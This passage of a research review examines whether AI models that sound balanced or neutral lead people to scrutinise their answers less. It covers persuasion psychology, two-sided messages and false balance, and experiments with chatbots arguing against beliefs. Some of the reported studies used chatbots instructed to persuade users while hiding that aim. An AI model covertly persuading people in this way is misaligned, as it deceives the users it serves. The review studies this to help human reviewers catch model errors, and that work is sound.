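The difference between the two gaps for all readers accounts for about 2% of the variation in attitudes that the other factors leave unexplained. If the true effect is as large as the observed one, a repeat of the study with the same number of students would reach statistical significance only about two times in three. The evidence that the two types of reader differed is weaker, with a p-value of almost exactly 0.05.

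The evidence that honesty reduces scrutiny is somewhat better, because Priester and Petty found this effect three times using two methods. Petty and colleagues also cite studies from 1978 and 1981 in which people scrutinised a message less when its source argued against self-interest. But much of this work comes from the psychologists who developed the theories being tested. The effect is probably real among readers who don't like to think hard, but its size is uncertain. The best way to measure it would be a large preregistered replication by researchers without a stake in the theory.

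If people expect an expert to be accurate, they have less reason to check what the expert says but more reason to read it, since they will probably learn something. *Source Expertise and Persuasion* (Clark, Wegener and colleagues, 2012) notes that researchers had generally expected people to read experts more carefully for this second reason. Its two studies suggest that the effect depends on whether the reader agrees. Readers who disagreed with a message's position scrutinised it more when it came from an expert, because they expected strong opposition. Those who agreed scrutinised it more when it came from a non-expert, because they expected weak support for their view.

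Readers therefore scrutinise an expert least when the expert agrees with them. If the same applies to sources that seem impartial, reviewers will be most likely to miss errors that favour their own side. A balanced answer includes something most readers disagree with, which might keep them alert, though presenting both sides may also have other effects.

### Is trusting the source a shortcut?

The two-route theory treats relying on a source and weighing arguments as different kinds of process. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that there is only one process, in which people draw conclusions from whatever they regard as evidence. Suppose an environmental scientist argues that freon should be banned because it destroys the ozone layer. One reader believes that people should stop using anything that harms the ozone layer, and so accepts the conclusion because of the argument. Another believes that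 experts are usually right, and accepts it because of the scientist's credentials. Both readers reach the conclusion by applying a general belief to a particular fact.

On this view, credentials and arguments have different effects only when they differ in some other respect, such as length, difficulty or relevance. A tired reader may use one line of credentials rather than a page of arguments because the credentials are easier to take in. A long, complicated account of someone's credentials should lose that advantage. Kruglanski and Thompson acknowledge that "veritable mountains" of published evidence seem to contradict them, but reply that many of those experiments tested only one kind of evidence or mixed the two together.

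Part of this disagreement is about labels, because the two-route theory already allows that facts about a source can be complicated and sometimes serve as arguments. But if a source can replace readers' thinking, direct it, increase it or reduce it, the theory predicts little until somebody specifies how much readers were already thinking.

Collins and colleagues raise a related objection. People in their experiments read short imaginary scenarios that had no bearing on their lives, so according to the two-route theory, they should have used the source as a simple cue. But they also used the content of the message to judge the source.

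Both objections change the explanation for why the gap between strong and weak arguments narrows for some readers when a source seems honest, but neither removes the finding. If there is only one process, a reviewer who trusts a measured answer is still reasoning, from roughly the premise that writers who sound fair are usually right. That premise may be false for a particular AI model. This view also suggests a remedy, since reluctant readers who respond to a short statement of neutrality should also respond to an equally short and relevant warning about the error rate.

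### Honest sources can be biased

Priester and Petty varied honesty, whereas an impartial manner signals an absence of bias. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, set out to show that people perceive honesty and bias separately, though researchers have often treated being honest and being unbiased as the same thing. In an example from Wallace quoted by Courthouse News, a grandmother says that her grandson is the best soccer player around, and everyone thinks she is honest but hardly anyone believes her.

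According to Courthouse News, 169 undergraduates in one of the studies read an invented story about aid workers making a decision. One worker, Roger, recommended sending aid to a place called Rutu. Science 2.0's *Fake news or just bias different from our own* reports that participants who learned of his previous connection to Rutu thought he was biased but also trustworthy, expert and likable. They found his recommendation less credible than did participants who didn't know about the connection.

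Mimikama's *Almost as unbelievable as fake news* describes a further study, unpublished at the time, in which changing position made a biased source more credible but had no effect on the credibility of a dishonest one. Presumably people think that a biased but honest speaker would switch sides only for a strong reason, while a liar might switch without one.

We therefore can't assume that the 1995 results for honest sources also hold for neutral ones. Wallace and her co-authors report separate effects on credibility and persuasion, but a source can become more credible without its readers becoming less careful. Neutrality could plausibly raise or lower scrutiny. Readers who suspect bias may look for what the source left out, and stop looking once they no longer suspect it. Or they may ignore a partisan source and read a neutral one closely because it seems worth the effort.

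The indirect method in the 1995 experiments comes closest to testing neutrality, because a speaker who argues against personal interest seems honest and also seems to have overcome a bias. Readers were less careful in those conditions too, which gives the hypothesis some support, but the method can't show whether they were less careful because the speaker seemed truthful or because the speaker seemed unbiased.

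### The content of a message changes trust in its source

Trust also depends on what a source says. In the Bayesian account described earlier, where an unreliable source in effect flips a coin, let r be the reader's belief that the source is reliable and h the probability that the reader gave the claim before hearing it. After the source makes the claim, the belief in its reliability should become

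r′ = r × h / [r × h + ½ (1 − r)].

A reader whose trust in a source starts at r = 0.80 should raise it to 0.88 after a plausible claim (h = 0.9) and lower it to 0.44 after an implausible one (h = 0.1). When readers already trust a source, an implausible claim lowers their trust much more than a plausible claim raises it.

Collins and colleagues asked 131 participants to rate a source's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading a claim. On average, ratings rose by 0.45 points after expected claims and fell by 1.12 after unexpected ones, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. In a repeat with 79 other people, ratings again rose by about half a point after expected claims. They fell by only 0.2 points after unexpected claims, and the margin of error was too wide to show whether they had really fallen.

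A third experiment, with 416 participants, avoided asking about reliability. Some participants read either an expected or an unexpected claim by a source, then rated how convincing they found a second claim by the same source. The second claim was the same for everyone, but they found it 0.64 points more convincing on average when the first had been expected. People evidently revise their view of a source without being prompted, and use that view to judge the source's next claim.

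This suggests that noticing one error could restore a reviewer's scrutiny. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model is either careful, with errors in 2% of its answers, or careless, with errors in 10%, and is 87.5% sure it is careful. The reviewer then expects errors in 3% of answers, which is below the break-even rate of 3.3% in the earlier example, so the reviewer doesn't check. If the reviewer then happens to notice an error, which a careless model is five times as likely to make, their confidence that the model is careful falls to 58% and the expected error rate rises to 5.3%. Checking is now worthwhile, and stays worthwhile until the reviewer has seen about 15 answers in a row that they know are right.

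Collins and colleagues measured belief, not checking, so their work isn't direct evidence that people behave this way. The correction also requires the reviewer to notice an error, and a reviewer who has stopped checking will rarely notice a subtle one.

Participants in these experiments also lowered their ratings because claims were unexpected, without knowing whether the claims were false. A source could therefore lose credibility by reporting a surprising truth. It could also gain credibility from an error that fits what the reader already believes, if the reader doesn't check it.

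## Does giving both sides make an error easier or harder to catch?

A balanced answer gives most readers at least one argument they disagree with, which could make them check the answer more or less carefully. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* describes a balanced correction as a signal that its writer has engaged with other views. Readers who take it that way may assume the writer has already looked for problems, and so not look for themselves. But opposing arguments also help readers check. Someone who reads the landlords' case alongside the case for rent caps can test each against the other, instead of having to think of the objections alone.

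Whether giving both sides makes an error easier or harder to catch may depend on what the opposing arguments are about. The tenants' arguments give readers reasons to favour rent caps, but no reason to doubt a false figure for how much caps reduce building, and readers would need such a reason to catch the error.

### Mentioning objections and answering them

Persuasion researchers call a message one-sided if it gives only the arguments for its conclusion, and two-sided if it also includes arguments against it. Some two-sided messages answer the opposing arguments, and others only mention them. In a 1999 meta-analysis, O'Keefe compared both kinds with one-sided messages and analyzed advertising separately from other topics.

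| Two-sided message | Credibility compared with one-sided | Persuasiveness compared with one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Answers objections, not advertising | Higher | Higher |
| Only mentions objections, not advertising | No significant difference | Lower |
| Answers objections, advertising (few studies) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Only mentions objections, advertising | Higher | No significant difference |

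Giving both sides has a small effect on persuasion. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports the effect as a correlation, which is positive when two-sided messages persuade people more than one-sided ones. The average correlation was 0.08 across 42 studies of messages that answered objections, and −0.05 across 65 studies of messages that only mentioned them. In both cases, whether the message was one-sided or two-sided explains less than 1% of the variation in how far people were persuaded.

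If the two kinds are combined, the effects cancel out. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed all 107 studies and found an average effect of −0.002. They also estimated that 95% of the effects in similar future studies should fall between −0.28 and 0.27. A particular two-sided message may therefore be noticeably more or less persuasive than its one-sided counterpart, but knowing that it is two-sided gives almost no help in predicting which.

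Credibility matters more here, because readers who find a source credible may check it less. Sources outside advertising gained credibility only when they answered objections, while advertisers gained it even by just mentioning them. This may be because people expect advertisers to praise their products, so one who admits a drawback seems to be arguing against self-interest. Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of two-sided advertising also found higher credibility and fewer negative thoughts among readers. That is some evidence that two-sided messages reduce counterarguing, but readers may also have had fewer objections because the advertisement had already dealt with them. O'Keefe and Hoeken excluded Eisend's work from their review because Eisend counted several results from the same participants separately.

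The balanced responses in PARETO, which both political sides approved of, set out two cases without answering either. If the results for other topics carry over, that format should add little credibility, and a model that recommends something and then answers the objections should gain more. But these studies compared messages that argue for a conclusion, and many balanced answers from AI models don't reach one. Users who suspect a model of serving its developer's interests may also treat it more like an advertiser. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* notes that researchers still need to test whether answering objections has the same benefits in back-and-forth arguments, which are closer to a conversation with a chatbot.

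The test with strong and weak arguments could show whether a gain in credibility also makes readers less careful. But the difference in persuasiveness that it measures may be small to begin with. In the 13 studies of argument strength that O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by about 0.4 standard deviations (r = 0.19).

The same research gives little support to the idea that readers use extra material to find faults. Across 18 studies in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, messages with more complete arguments were more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.14, even though spelling out every step gives readers more to object to. Some readers may have looked for faults and found the arguments sound, so this doesn't rule the idea out.

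### When an AI argues against its own answer

In *Adjust for Trust* (2026), Srinivasan and Thomason gave people reasons to think that an AI's recommendation might be wrong. Laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and medical doctors chose among four diagnoses. Each person worked through 30 problems. They first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's recommendation and confidence figure and could change their answer. Finally, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

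Without any intervention, doctors accepted advice more readily when their trust was higher, whether or not the advice was right. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses that conflicted with their own first answer, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct ones, compared with 40% otherwise. Trust seems to have lowered their acceptance threshold.

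The researchers then added counter-explanations, in which GPT-4o gave one or two reasons why the recommended option might be wrong without rejecting it outright. For example, the AI might recommend a diagnosis of bronchitis but describe circumstances in which the illness would be something else. One group saw no counter-explanations, another saw one with every recommendation, and a third saw them only when their trust was above 8.

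The third group did best. At moments of high trust, it accepted wrong advice 10–23% less often than the group without counter-explanations, depending on the task and on how well the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. Total inappropriate reliance, the rate of accepting wrong advice plus the rate of rejecting right advice, fell by 19–36%. Because the total fell by as much as 36% and acceptance of wrong advice by no more than 23%, people in at least one setting must also have rejected right advice less often. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have rejected it more often, so at least some of them had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

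This is the best evidence here that arguments against an answer can help people catch errors in it. It fits earlier studies that Srinivasan and Thomason cite, in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when an AI presented evidence for the alternatives than when it only supported its own answer. But the groups were small, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each. The main comparison also used only moments when trust was high, so people who often trusted the AI contributed more of the data.

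Counter-explanations helped less when people saw them every time. On science questions with an overconfident AI, people who always saw them did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may examine counter-explanations less closely when they always appear. A model trained to give both sides will do so whether or not the user trusts it too much. If users get used to the second side, they may stop reading it as a warning.

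Part of the benefit may also come from the interruption. In another experiment, the researchers made people wait ten seconds before their final decision when trust was high, without giving them any new reasons. This also reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) describes a similar idea in a spreadsheet tool built by Sarkar and colleagues. A language model suggests an action and adds a short critique of it, which led users to pause and think before accepting the suggestion.

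The AI's answers in these tasks were also easier to check than most balanced answers. Each problem had a short list of possible answers, so people who doubted one knew what the alternatives were, and they found out after every problem whether the AI had been right. Someone who asks about rent caps has no such list and usually doesn't find out whether the answer was right.

The counter-explanations could not reveal how the AI had gone wrong, either, because the researchers chose at random whether each recommendation would be correct, and GPT-4o wrote reasons for and against every option. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation that people find plausible or useful from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. The experiment shows that a counter-explanation can be useful without being faithful,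 provided it contains relevant facts, which a real model might not know.

### A balanced answer with one fact missing

Suppose a patient takes potassium tablets and asks a model about starting an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood pressure drug. The model lists three points in favour: the drug lowers blood pressure, reduces the risk of a stroke and needs only one tablet a day. It also lists three against: a possible dry cough, dizziness and the need for regular blood tests. All six points are true, but the answer doesn't mention that ACE inhibitors can raise the level of potassium in the blood, and that taking potassium tablets as well can make it dangerously high.

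Comparing the two lists won't help the patient find the omission, because the lists don't contradict each other. The list of drawbacks may even make the omission harder to notice. If the answer had mentioned only benefits, the patient might have asked about drawbacks. Given a list of them, the patient may assume it covers the important ones.

A human adviser who lists drawbacks may well be less likely to have missed one. But a model trained to give both sides lists drawbacks whether or not it has missed one, so the list, like a measured tone, is no reason to skip asking a pharmacist.

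A one-sentence warning that the drug may be unsafe for people who take potassium could have prevented the mistake. Like the counter-explanations in the experiment, it describes a case where the advice would be wrong, so the patient can check whether it applies. A general list of pros and cons doesn't do that. Asking the model for such cases may help if it can identify the interaction but left it out. If it can't, the warning will probably still be missing. This is one argument for debate, where a second model has an incentive to find what the first one missed.

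### When equal space is the error

False balance means giving equal space to positions with unequal evidence. An answer could give one paragraph to scientists who think humans are causing global warming and one to scientists who don't, and report both views accurately. It would still mislead readers about how many scientists hold each view. The answer omits that proportion, and adding more detail to both paragraphs wouldn't supply it.

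*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) tested an article of this kind on 714 Americans. The article first presented scientists whose research supported human-caused warming, then contrarian scientists who rejected it and offered other explanations. Before the article, participants read a text about studies that found 97% agreement among scientists, a text about how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public, both texts, or neither. A control group didn't read the article. Everyone then estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming.

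| What participants read | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| No article (control) | 68.9% |
| Balanced article only | 63.5% |
| Warning about false balance, then article | 70.0% |
| The 97% figure, then article | 86.1% |
| Both texts, then article | 83.9% |

The balanced article lowered the estimate by 5.4 percentage points, and by more among supporters of free markets. The average effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The article had no significant effect on the other measures, which included belief in human-caused warming, support for climate policies and trust in either group of scientists. The article therefore seems to have slightly misled people about the state of the evidence without clearly changing their other views.

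Participants who first read the warning gave about the same estimate as the control group, so they seem to have discounted the article's impression of an even debate. The 97% figure raised the estimate much further, and adding the warning to it brought no extra benefit. The comparison favors the figure, because it nearly answered the question and participants only had to remember and believe it. Still, readers can learn from a warning that a debate may be misleading, but not what the true proportion is. An AI model that presents two sides could give that proportion where there is one, though it would then look less balanced to anyone who disagrees.

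People can also trust a source that gives equal space to unequal evidence. For *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot called Infobot that offered eight news articles about climate change, four with mainstream views and four with alternative ones, including claims of a secret agenda. Participants read summaries of at least four articles, then rated the chatbot on a seven-point scale.

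People with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted the chatbot more than others did, though the researchers had expected them to trust it less. In the first study, with 177 participants, those who scored high on general conspiracy beliefs gave it an average trust rating of 5.48, compared with 4.39 for those who scored low. The two groups didn't differ significantly in their belief in human-caused warming, so the researchers ran a second study with people chosen for their views on climate conspiracies. The 23 who believed in these conspiracies gave an average rating of 5.54, compared with 4.54 for the 35 others.

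Dubey and colleagues suggest that the believers felt mainstream media had neglected their views, and that they valued a source that included them. Research on corrections offers some support for this. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* cites a study in which two-sided corrections worked especially well on people with stronger false beliefs, partly because they appreciated the source acknowledging their view.

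However, everyone used the same balanced chatbot, so the studies can't show that balance caused the trust. In the first study, the instructions had told participants that such chatbots present "a balanced selection of news items". Participants may have been responding to that claim, to the articles or to chatbots in general. Comparing the balanced chatbot with one that offered seven mainstream articles and one alternative article would have been more informative.

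The first study also recorded reading times, but they don't establish that people read a trusted source less carefully. The believers trusted the chatbot more and spent less time on three of the four mainstream articles, averaging 13 seconds on one of them, compared with 30 for the other group. But they also spent less time on one of the alternative articles, and they were much younger. Half of them were between 26 and 40, compared with 17% of the other group, so they may have just read faster. They may also have skipped through views they disliked, whatever they thought of the chatbot.

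Dubey recognises that the chatbot's format could make misinformation look legitimate, and says that balance on climate change is "not a neutral act in itself" (Dolan, 2026, *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*). If the format did lead the believers to trust the chatbot, it did so while giving claims of a secret agenda the same standing as mainstream science. They might have trusted it less if its selection had been more accurate, with fewer of those claims.

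## Do people argue back less when they believe an AI is neutral?

People may believe an AI is neutral before they read its answer. Communication researchers use the term "machine heuristic" for the assumption that machines are more objective than people because machines follow rules and have no feelings or interests of their own. Anyone who assumes this will think an AI is impartial whether or not its developer trained it to sound balanced.

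Believing that an AI is neutral matters most when the AI contradicts someone. People who suspect a speaker has an agenda have a reason to counterargue, or think of reasons the speaker is wrong. If a source that seems neutral affects people as the honest sources in Priester and Petty's experiments did, some people will read it less carefully and argue back less.

### Does an AI seem more neutral than a person?

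*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments in which about 2,100 participants read messages that contradicted their own views. Everyone in an experiment read the same message, but the researchers told some of them that an AI had written it and others that a person or group had. In the first two experiments, the message was about universal healthcare. Participants rated how biased and informative the source was, and how much it intended to persuade them.

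| Experiment | Supposed source | Bias | Informativeness | Persuasive intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ChatGPT | 4.14 | 6.16 | 5.17 |
| First | Another participant | 4.64 | 5.30 | 5.59 |
| Second | ChatGPT | 4.21 | 6.35 | 5.26 |
| Second | An expert | 5.06 | 5.82 | 6.54 |

All six differences between ChatGPT and the human sources were statistically significant. Participants even found the message more informative when they thought ChatGPT, rather than an expert, had written it. In Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala attributes these results to people's belief that AI has no intent to persuade, no inherent bias and access to a great deal of information.

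The other two experiments compared Google's Bard with a social media influencer on vaccination, and Google's PaLM 2 with an advocacy group on gun control. Participants felt more receptive to the opposing position, and were more willing to share the message, when they thought it came from the AI. After the gun control message, they also felt slightly warmer towards people on the other side. These comparisons favour the AI more than the comparison with the expert does. An advocacy group, for example, exists to promote a cause, so almost any source would seem neutral beside it.

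Readers can also be more receptive to a message without checking it less. In the vaccination experiment, participants were more willing to look for further information when the source was an AI. Someone who reads more about the opposing position may be more likely to notice a mistake in the original message. The experiments show that people can see a source as more neutral because they think it is an AI, but they don't show that readers then accept more mistakes.

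In a more recent experiment, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found the opposite about neutrality. They recruited people in the US and UK with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, then discussed it for three rounds with Claude Sonnet 4, which had instructions to argue against it. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI, and others that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make the human identities believable, they delayed replies and added occasional spelling mistakes. A control group discussed the fire department with the model instead.

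Belief in the theory fell by 7 points out of 100 among participants who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a person. It hardly changed in the control group. Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed person, by about half a standard deviation (d = −0.52), and as more of a threat to their freedom to decide. They reported counterarguing slightly more against the AI, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

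Ballot and colleagues estimated how much of the difference in persuasion was due to perceived neutrality. Participants rated the supposed person 0.68 points more neutral on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of perceived neutrality was associated with a fall in belief about 5.65 points larger. Multiplying the two gives about 3.8 points, roughly two-thirds of the 5.9-point gap between the groups.

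That estimate fits the idea that people resist a source less when it seems neutral. But participants rated neutrality only after the conversation, so being persuaded could have led them to rate their partner as more neutral. Someone who has just given up a belief may prefer to think a fair-minded person talked them out of it. The human group also excluded 87 people who doubted their partner was human, so those who remained may have been more trusting than average.

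As in the COVID-19 experiment, an AI seemed less neutral than a person in a German experiment with 1,059 adults. They all read the same explanation of nanoparticles in sunscreen, but some thought it came from a chatbot and others thought it came from a scientist. They rated the scientist as more objective and more trustworthy. On a seven-point scale, the scientist scored 5.64 for trustworthiness and the chatbot scored 5.11.

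The results may differ because the studies used different human sources. A student or a scientist has less obvious reason to push a view than an influencer does. But that can't explain why ChatGPT seemed less biased than an expert on healthcare. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of language models after disappointing experiences and negative news coverage, especially on questions of health. The timing is consistent with this, since Lu and colleagues used models that Google offered in 2023, while Claude Sonnet 4 came out in 2025.

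People also differ in how strongly they hold the machine heuristic. Among participants who knew they were talking to an AI, those who agreed more with statements such as "AI is better than humans at discussing my beliefs" rated it as more neutral (a correlation of 0.51) and changed their minds more (0.33). They answered these questions after the conversation, so some may have been describing how well it had gone. Still, the heuristic is probably a belief that some people hold about some machines rather than a general rule about how people see AI.

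### Labels that make no difference

In several other experiments, persuasion didn't depend on whether people thought they were dealing with an AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o, which was labelled an AI for some and an "expert" for others. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels. However, "expert" doesn't necessarily mean a person. Only 45% of that group later described their partner in terms that clearly implied a human, and 21% suspected an AI. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

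Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) used a clearer label in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They labelled it as the work of an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or left it unlabelled, and about nine in ten participants believed the human label. Support for the policy rose by 9.7 points on average. It rose by 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one (margin of error from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more). The AI label may therefore have made the messages slightly less persuasive than the human label did, but not much less.

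The participants also judged the message's accuracy, which is closer to reviewing it, and the labels made no significant difference to that either. But the researchers had already corrected the factual errors in the messages, so a more suspicious reader would have had none to find.

*Artificial Influence?* describes an experiment in which 1,690 Americans with false or unsupported beliefs talked to ChatGPT. The researchers told each participant that they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert or a fellow respondent who disagreed with them. ChatGPT was no more persuasive under its own name than as a fellow respondent, but it was more persuasive as an expert. People who thought AI was more objective weren't more persuaded by it. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Goel (2025), one of the researchers, points out that there was little evidence that people were persuaded because the source was an AI.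 Goel adds that this could change if public trust in AI falls.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* found that people who believed their debate opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards the opponent's position than people who believed it was human. But the study did not assign these beliefs, and people may have decided they were debating an AI because their opponent argued so well.

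Labeling a message as AI-written is a crude way to study neutrality because the label changes several beliefs at once. Readers may think the source is less partisan but also less wise, or better informed but less sincere. These effects could cancel out, so a study could find no difference even if perceived neutrality had an effect. A better test would change how neutral people believe the AI is without changing who they think wrote the message.

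### Warning people that an AI is biased against them

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ran such a test on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants discussed one such belief for three rounds with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), which was told to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

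Before the conversation, the researchers gave participants one of four introductions:

- no information about bias
- a general notice that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to prevent it, and are helpful tools rather than final authorities
- a light warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party the participant opposed
- a heavy warning that added facts about the political ties of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi

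All the facts and photographs were real. The researchers chose the ones that would make the company look hostile to the participant's side.

Among people who were told nothing about bias, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the light warning and 0.86 after the heavy one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. Among people who had agreed strongly with the mistaken belief, 34% abandoned it with no warning, compared with 22% after the heavy warning.

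The researchers had considered three ways a warning might work. People might use the AI's bias as a shortcut and stop paying attention, in which case they should write less. They might instead dismiss its evidence or argue with it.

To find out, the researchers used another model, GPT-5-mini, to compare transcripts two at a time and decide which participant was more argumentative. They took 2,010 transcripts and compared each with about 60 others. They then turned the verdicts into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which is also a common way to rank sports teams. In its basic form, the chance that the model picks transcript i over transcript j is

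P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)),

where θᵢ and θⱼ are the two scores. If one participant scores one point higher than another, the model should pick that participant about 73% of the time. The researchers scored dismissiveness in the same way.

Participants who read the heavy warning wrote more and argued more, with little sign that they were more dismissive. This is the most direct evidence here that beliefs about an AI's neutrality affect how much people argue back. Participants seem to have put more effort into the conversation when they thought the AI was biased, which counts against the idea that people treat distrust as a reason to stop thinking.

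However, participants may not have put that effort into finding out whether the AI was right. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret the result as motivated reasoning, in which people look for ways to defend what their side believes. Two details support this interpretation. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general notice did, although the general notice also gave people a reason to be careful. And the effect persisted when the researchers controlled for whether the mistaken belief was typical of the participant's own party.

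The second detail matters because a partisan warning should sometimes make an argument more convincing. Suppose a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left, and ChatGPT then argues against rent control. Criticism of a policy popular on the left is usually more believable when it comes from a left-leaning source, so a reader who was correcting for bias would discount this argument less than one in favour of rent control. If people resisted it anyway, they were probably reacting to ChatGPT's supposed leaning rather than using it to judge the argument. The study was too small to establish this for each combination of party and topic.

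People may use doubts about accuracy in the same way. In Amaddio and colleagues' experiment with an automated fact-checker, when participants had read that the system was only 67% accurate, their views on gun control had more influence on whether they still endorsed the false claim. People seem to have used the low figure as grounds to reject a correction they disliked.

Even after the heavy warning, the persuasive effect was 72% of its original size, and trust in AI chatbots fell by only a tenth of a standard deviation. If perceived neutrality were the main reason people accept what an AI tells them, a photograph of its maker with a political opponent should have reduced persuasion more. But these were short warnings before a single conversation, and years of hearing politicians attack AI companies could have a larger effect.

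The experiment also made ChatGPT seem less neutral than usual, whereas training for impartiality is meant to make a model seem more neutral. The two changes may not have equal and opposite effects on how much people argue back. Most participants who had no warning didn't have strong opinions about ChatGPT's politics, so an even more neutral manner may not reduce suspicion much further.

### Disclosing an instruction to persuade

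Learning what an AI's operator wants from it can also stop people from seeing it as neutral. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this in the last week of July 2026, just before a European Union rule began requiring chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. They wanted to compare that kind of disclosure with a more informative one.

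In one experiment, 1,500 UK adults chatted with a model that argued for one of 60 policies. Its instructions were to persuade them with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. One group saw no label. Another saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it. A third saw the same label plus a notice that the model had instructions to change their opinion and hide that aim. The notice quoted the first part of those instructions.

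Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI label. The study was large enough to rule out all but a small effect of the label. The label added little information, since at least 98% of participants in every group realised they were talking to an AI. The fuller disclosure cut the rise to 6.3 points, and the estimates showed a reduction for all 60 policies.

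Participants who saw the fuller disclosure also reported more counterarguing, by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. That measure included a statement that they had looked for flaws in the chatbot's arguments, which is close to what this report means by scrutiny. They found the conversation more manipulative and the chatbot less likeable, but they weren't significantly angrier. They also sent slightly more messages after the two compulsory rounds than people who saw no label, so they weren't hurrying to leave.

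This looks more like the response to the bias warnings than like partisan resistance. Participants who opposed a policy at the start counterargued more in general, but the researchers found no evidence that the disclosure affected them differently from participants who already supported it. Supporters had no view to defend against a chatbot that recommended the policy, so if they too looked for flaws, they may have been responding sensibly to being told that the chatbot would present only one side.

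The result may not be an effect of neutrality alone. Participants in every group knew that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy, so even those who saw no label had little reason to think the chatbot was impartial, and it still moved them by 12.6 points. The disclosure also revealed an instruction to conceal, which is evidence of dishonesty as well as bias. Wallace and colleagues found that people treat dishonesty and bias differently, and this experiment can't separate their effects. Participants also reported their counterarguing after giving their final opinion, so some may have noticed that they hadn't changed their minds and concluded that they must have been looking for flaws.

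*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found no clear effect from a similar disclosure, which told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The researchers removed possible causes one at a time to find out why conversations with AI weaken belief in conspiracy theories. They tested apparent neutrality because participants in the original experiment had expected a neutral AI. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in the standard conversation and by 9.1 points with the disclosure, which was not a detectable difference.

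The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Costello and colleagues gave the disclosure to just over 130 people, so they could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points. A 28% reduction, like the one after the heavy bias warning, would have been about 3 points, which they could easily have missed. But they estimate a probability of at least 97% that half or more of the effect remained, so a reduction as large as the one in the UK experiment is unlikely.

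The disclosures and topics also differed. Telling people that an AI will try to persuade them is milder than showing them an instruction to hide the attempt. Evidence can settle whether the moon landing happened, while support for a policy depends partly on values and on which facts somebody chooses to mention. An advocate's motives would plausibly matter more for policy questions.

### Arguing more without catching more errors

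Costello and colleagues also tested a version in which the AI still had instructions to persuade and denied the conspiracy theory, but couldn't use facts or reasoned arguments. It used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy instead. Belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard conversation. But halving the length of the AI's replies didn't detectably weaken the effect, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate.

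The content of the conversation mattered much more than how neutral the AI seemed. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, by about 2 extra points for each point on a seven-point trust scale. But even among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, the conversation still reduced belief by 10.7 points more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did.

Comparing evidence with stories resembles how psychologists measure scrutiny, which is to test whether strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones. Evidence persuaded participants far more than stories did, even though nobody had told them to be suspicious of the AI, so they were evidently still paying attention to what it wrote. But telling evidence from stories is much easier than noticing that one figure among 20 is wrong.

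Nearly all these studies measure how far people moved towards the AI's position, which in many of them was the better supported one. A participant who resisted ChatGPT's case on tax cuts kept a belief that most economists reject. In the terms used for reviewers, the warning made people reject more right answers, but this result doesn't show whether they would also have rejected more wrong ones.

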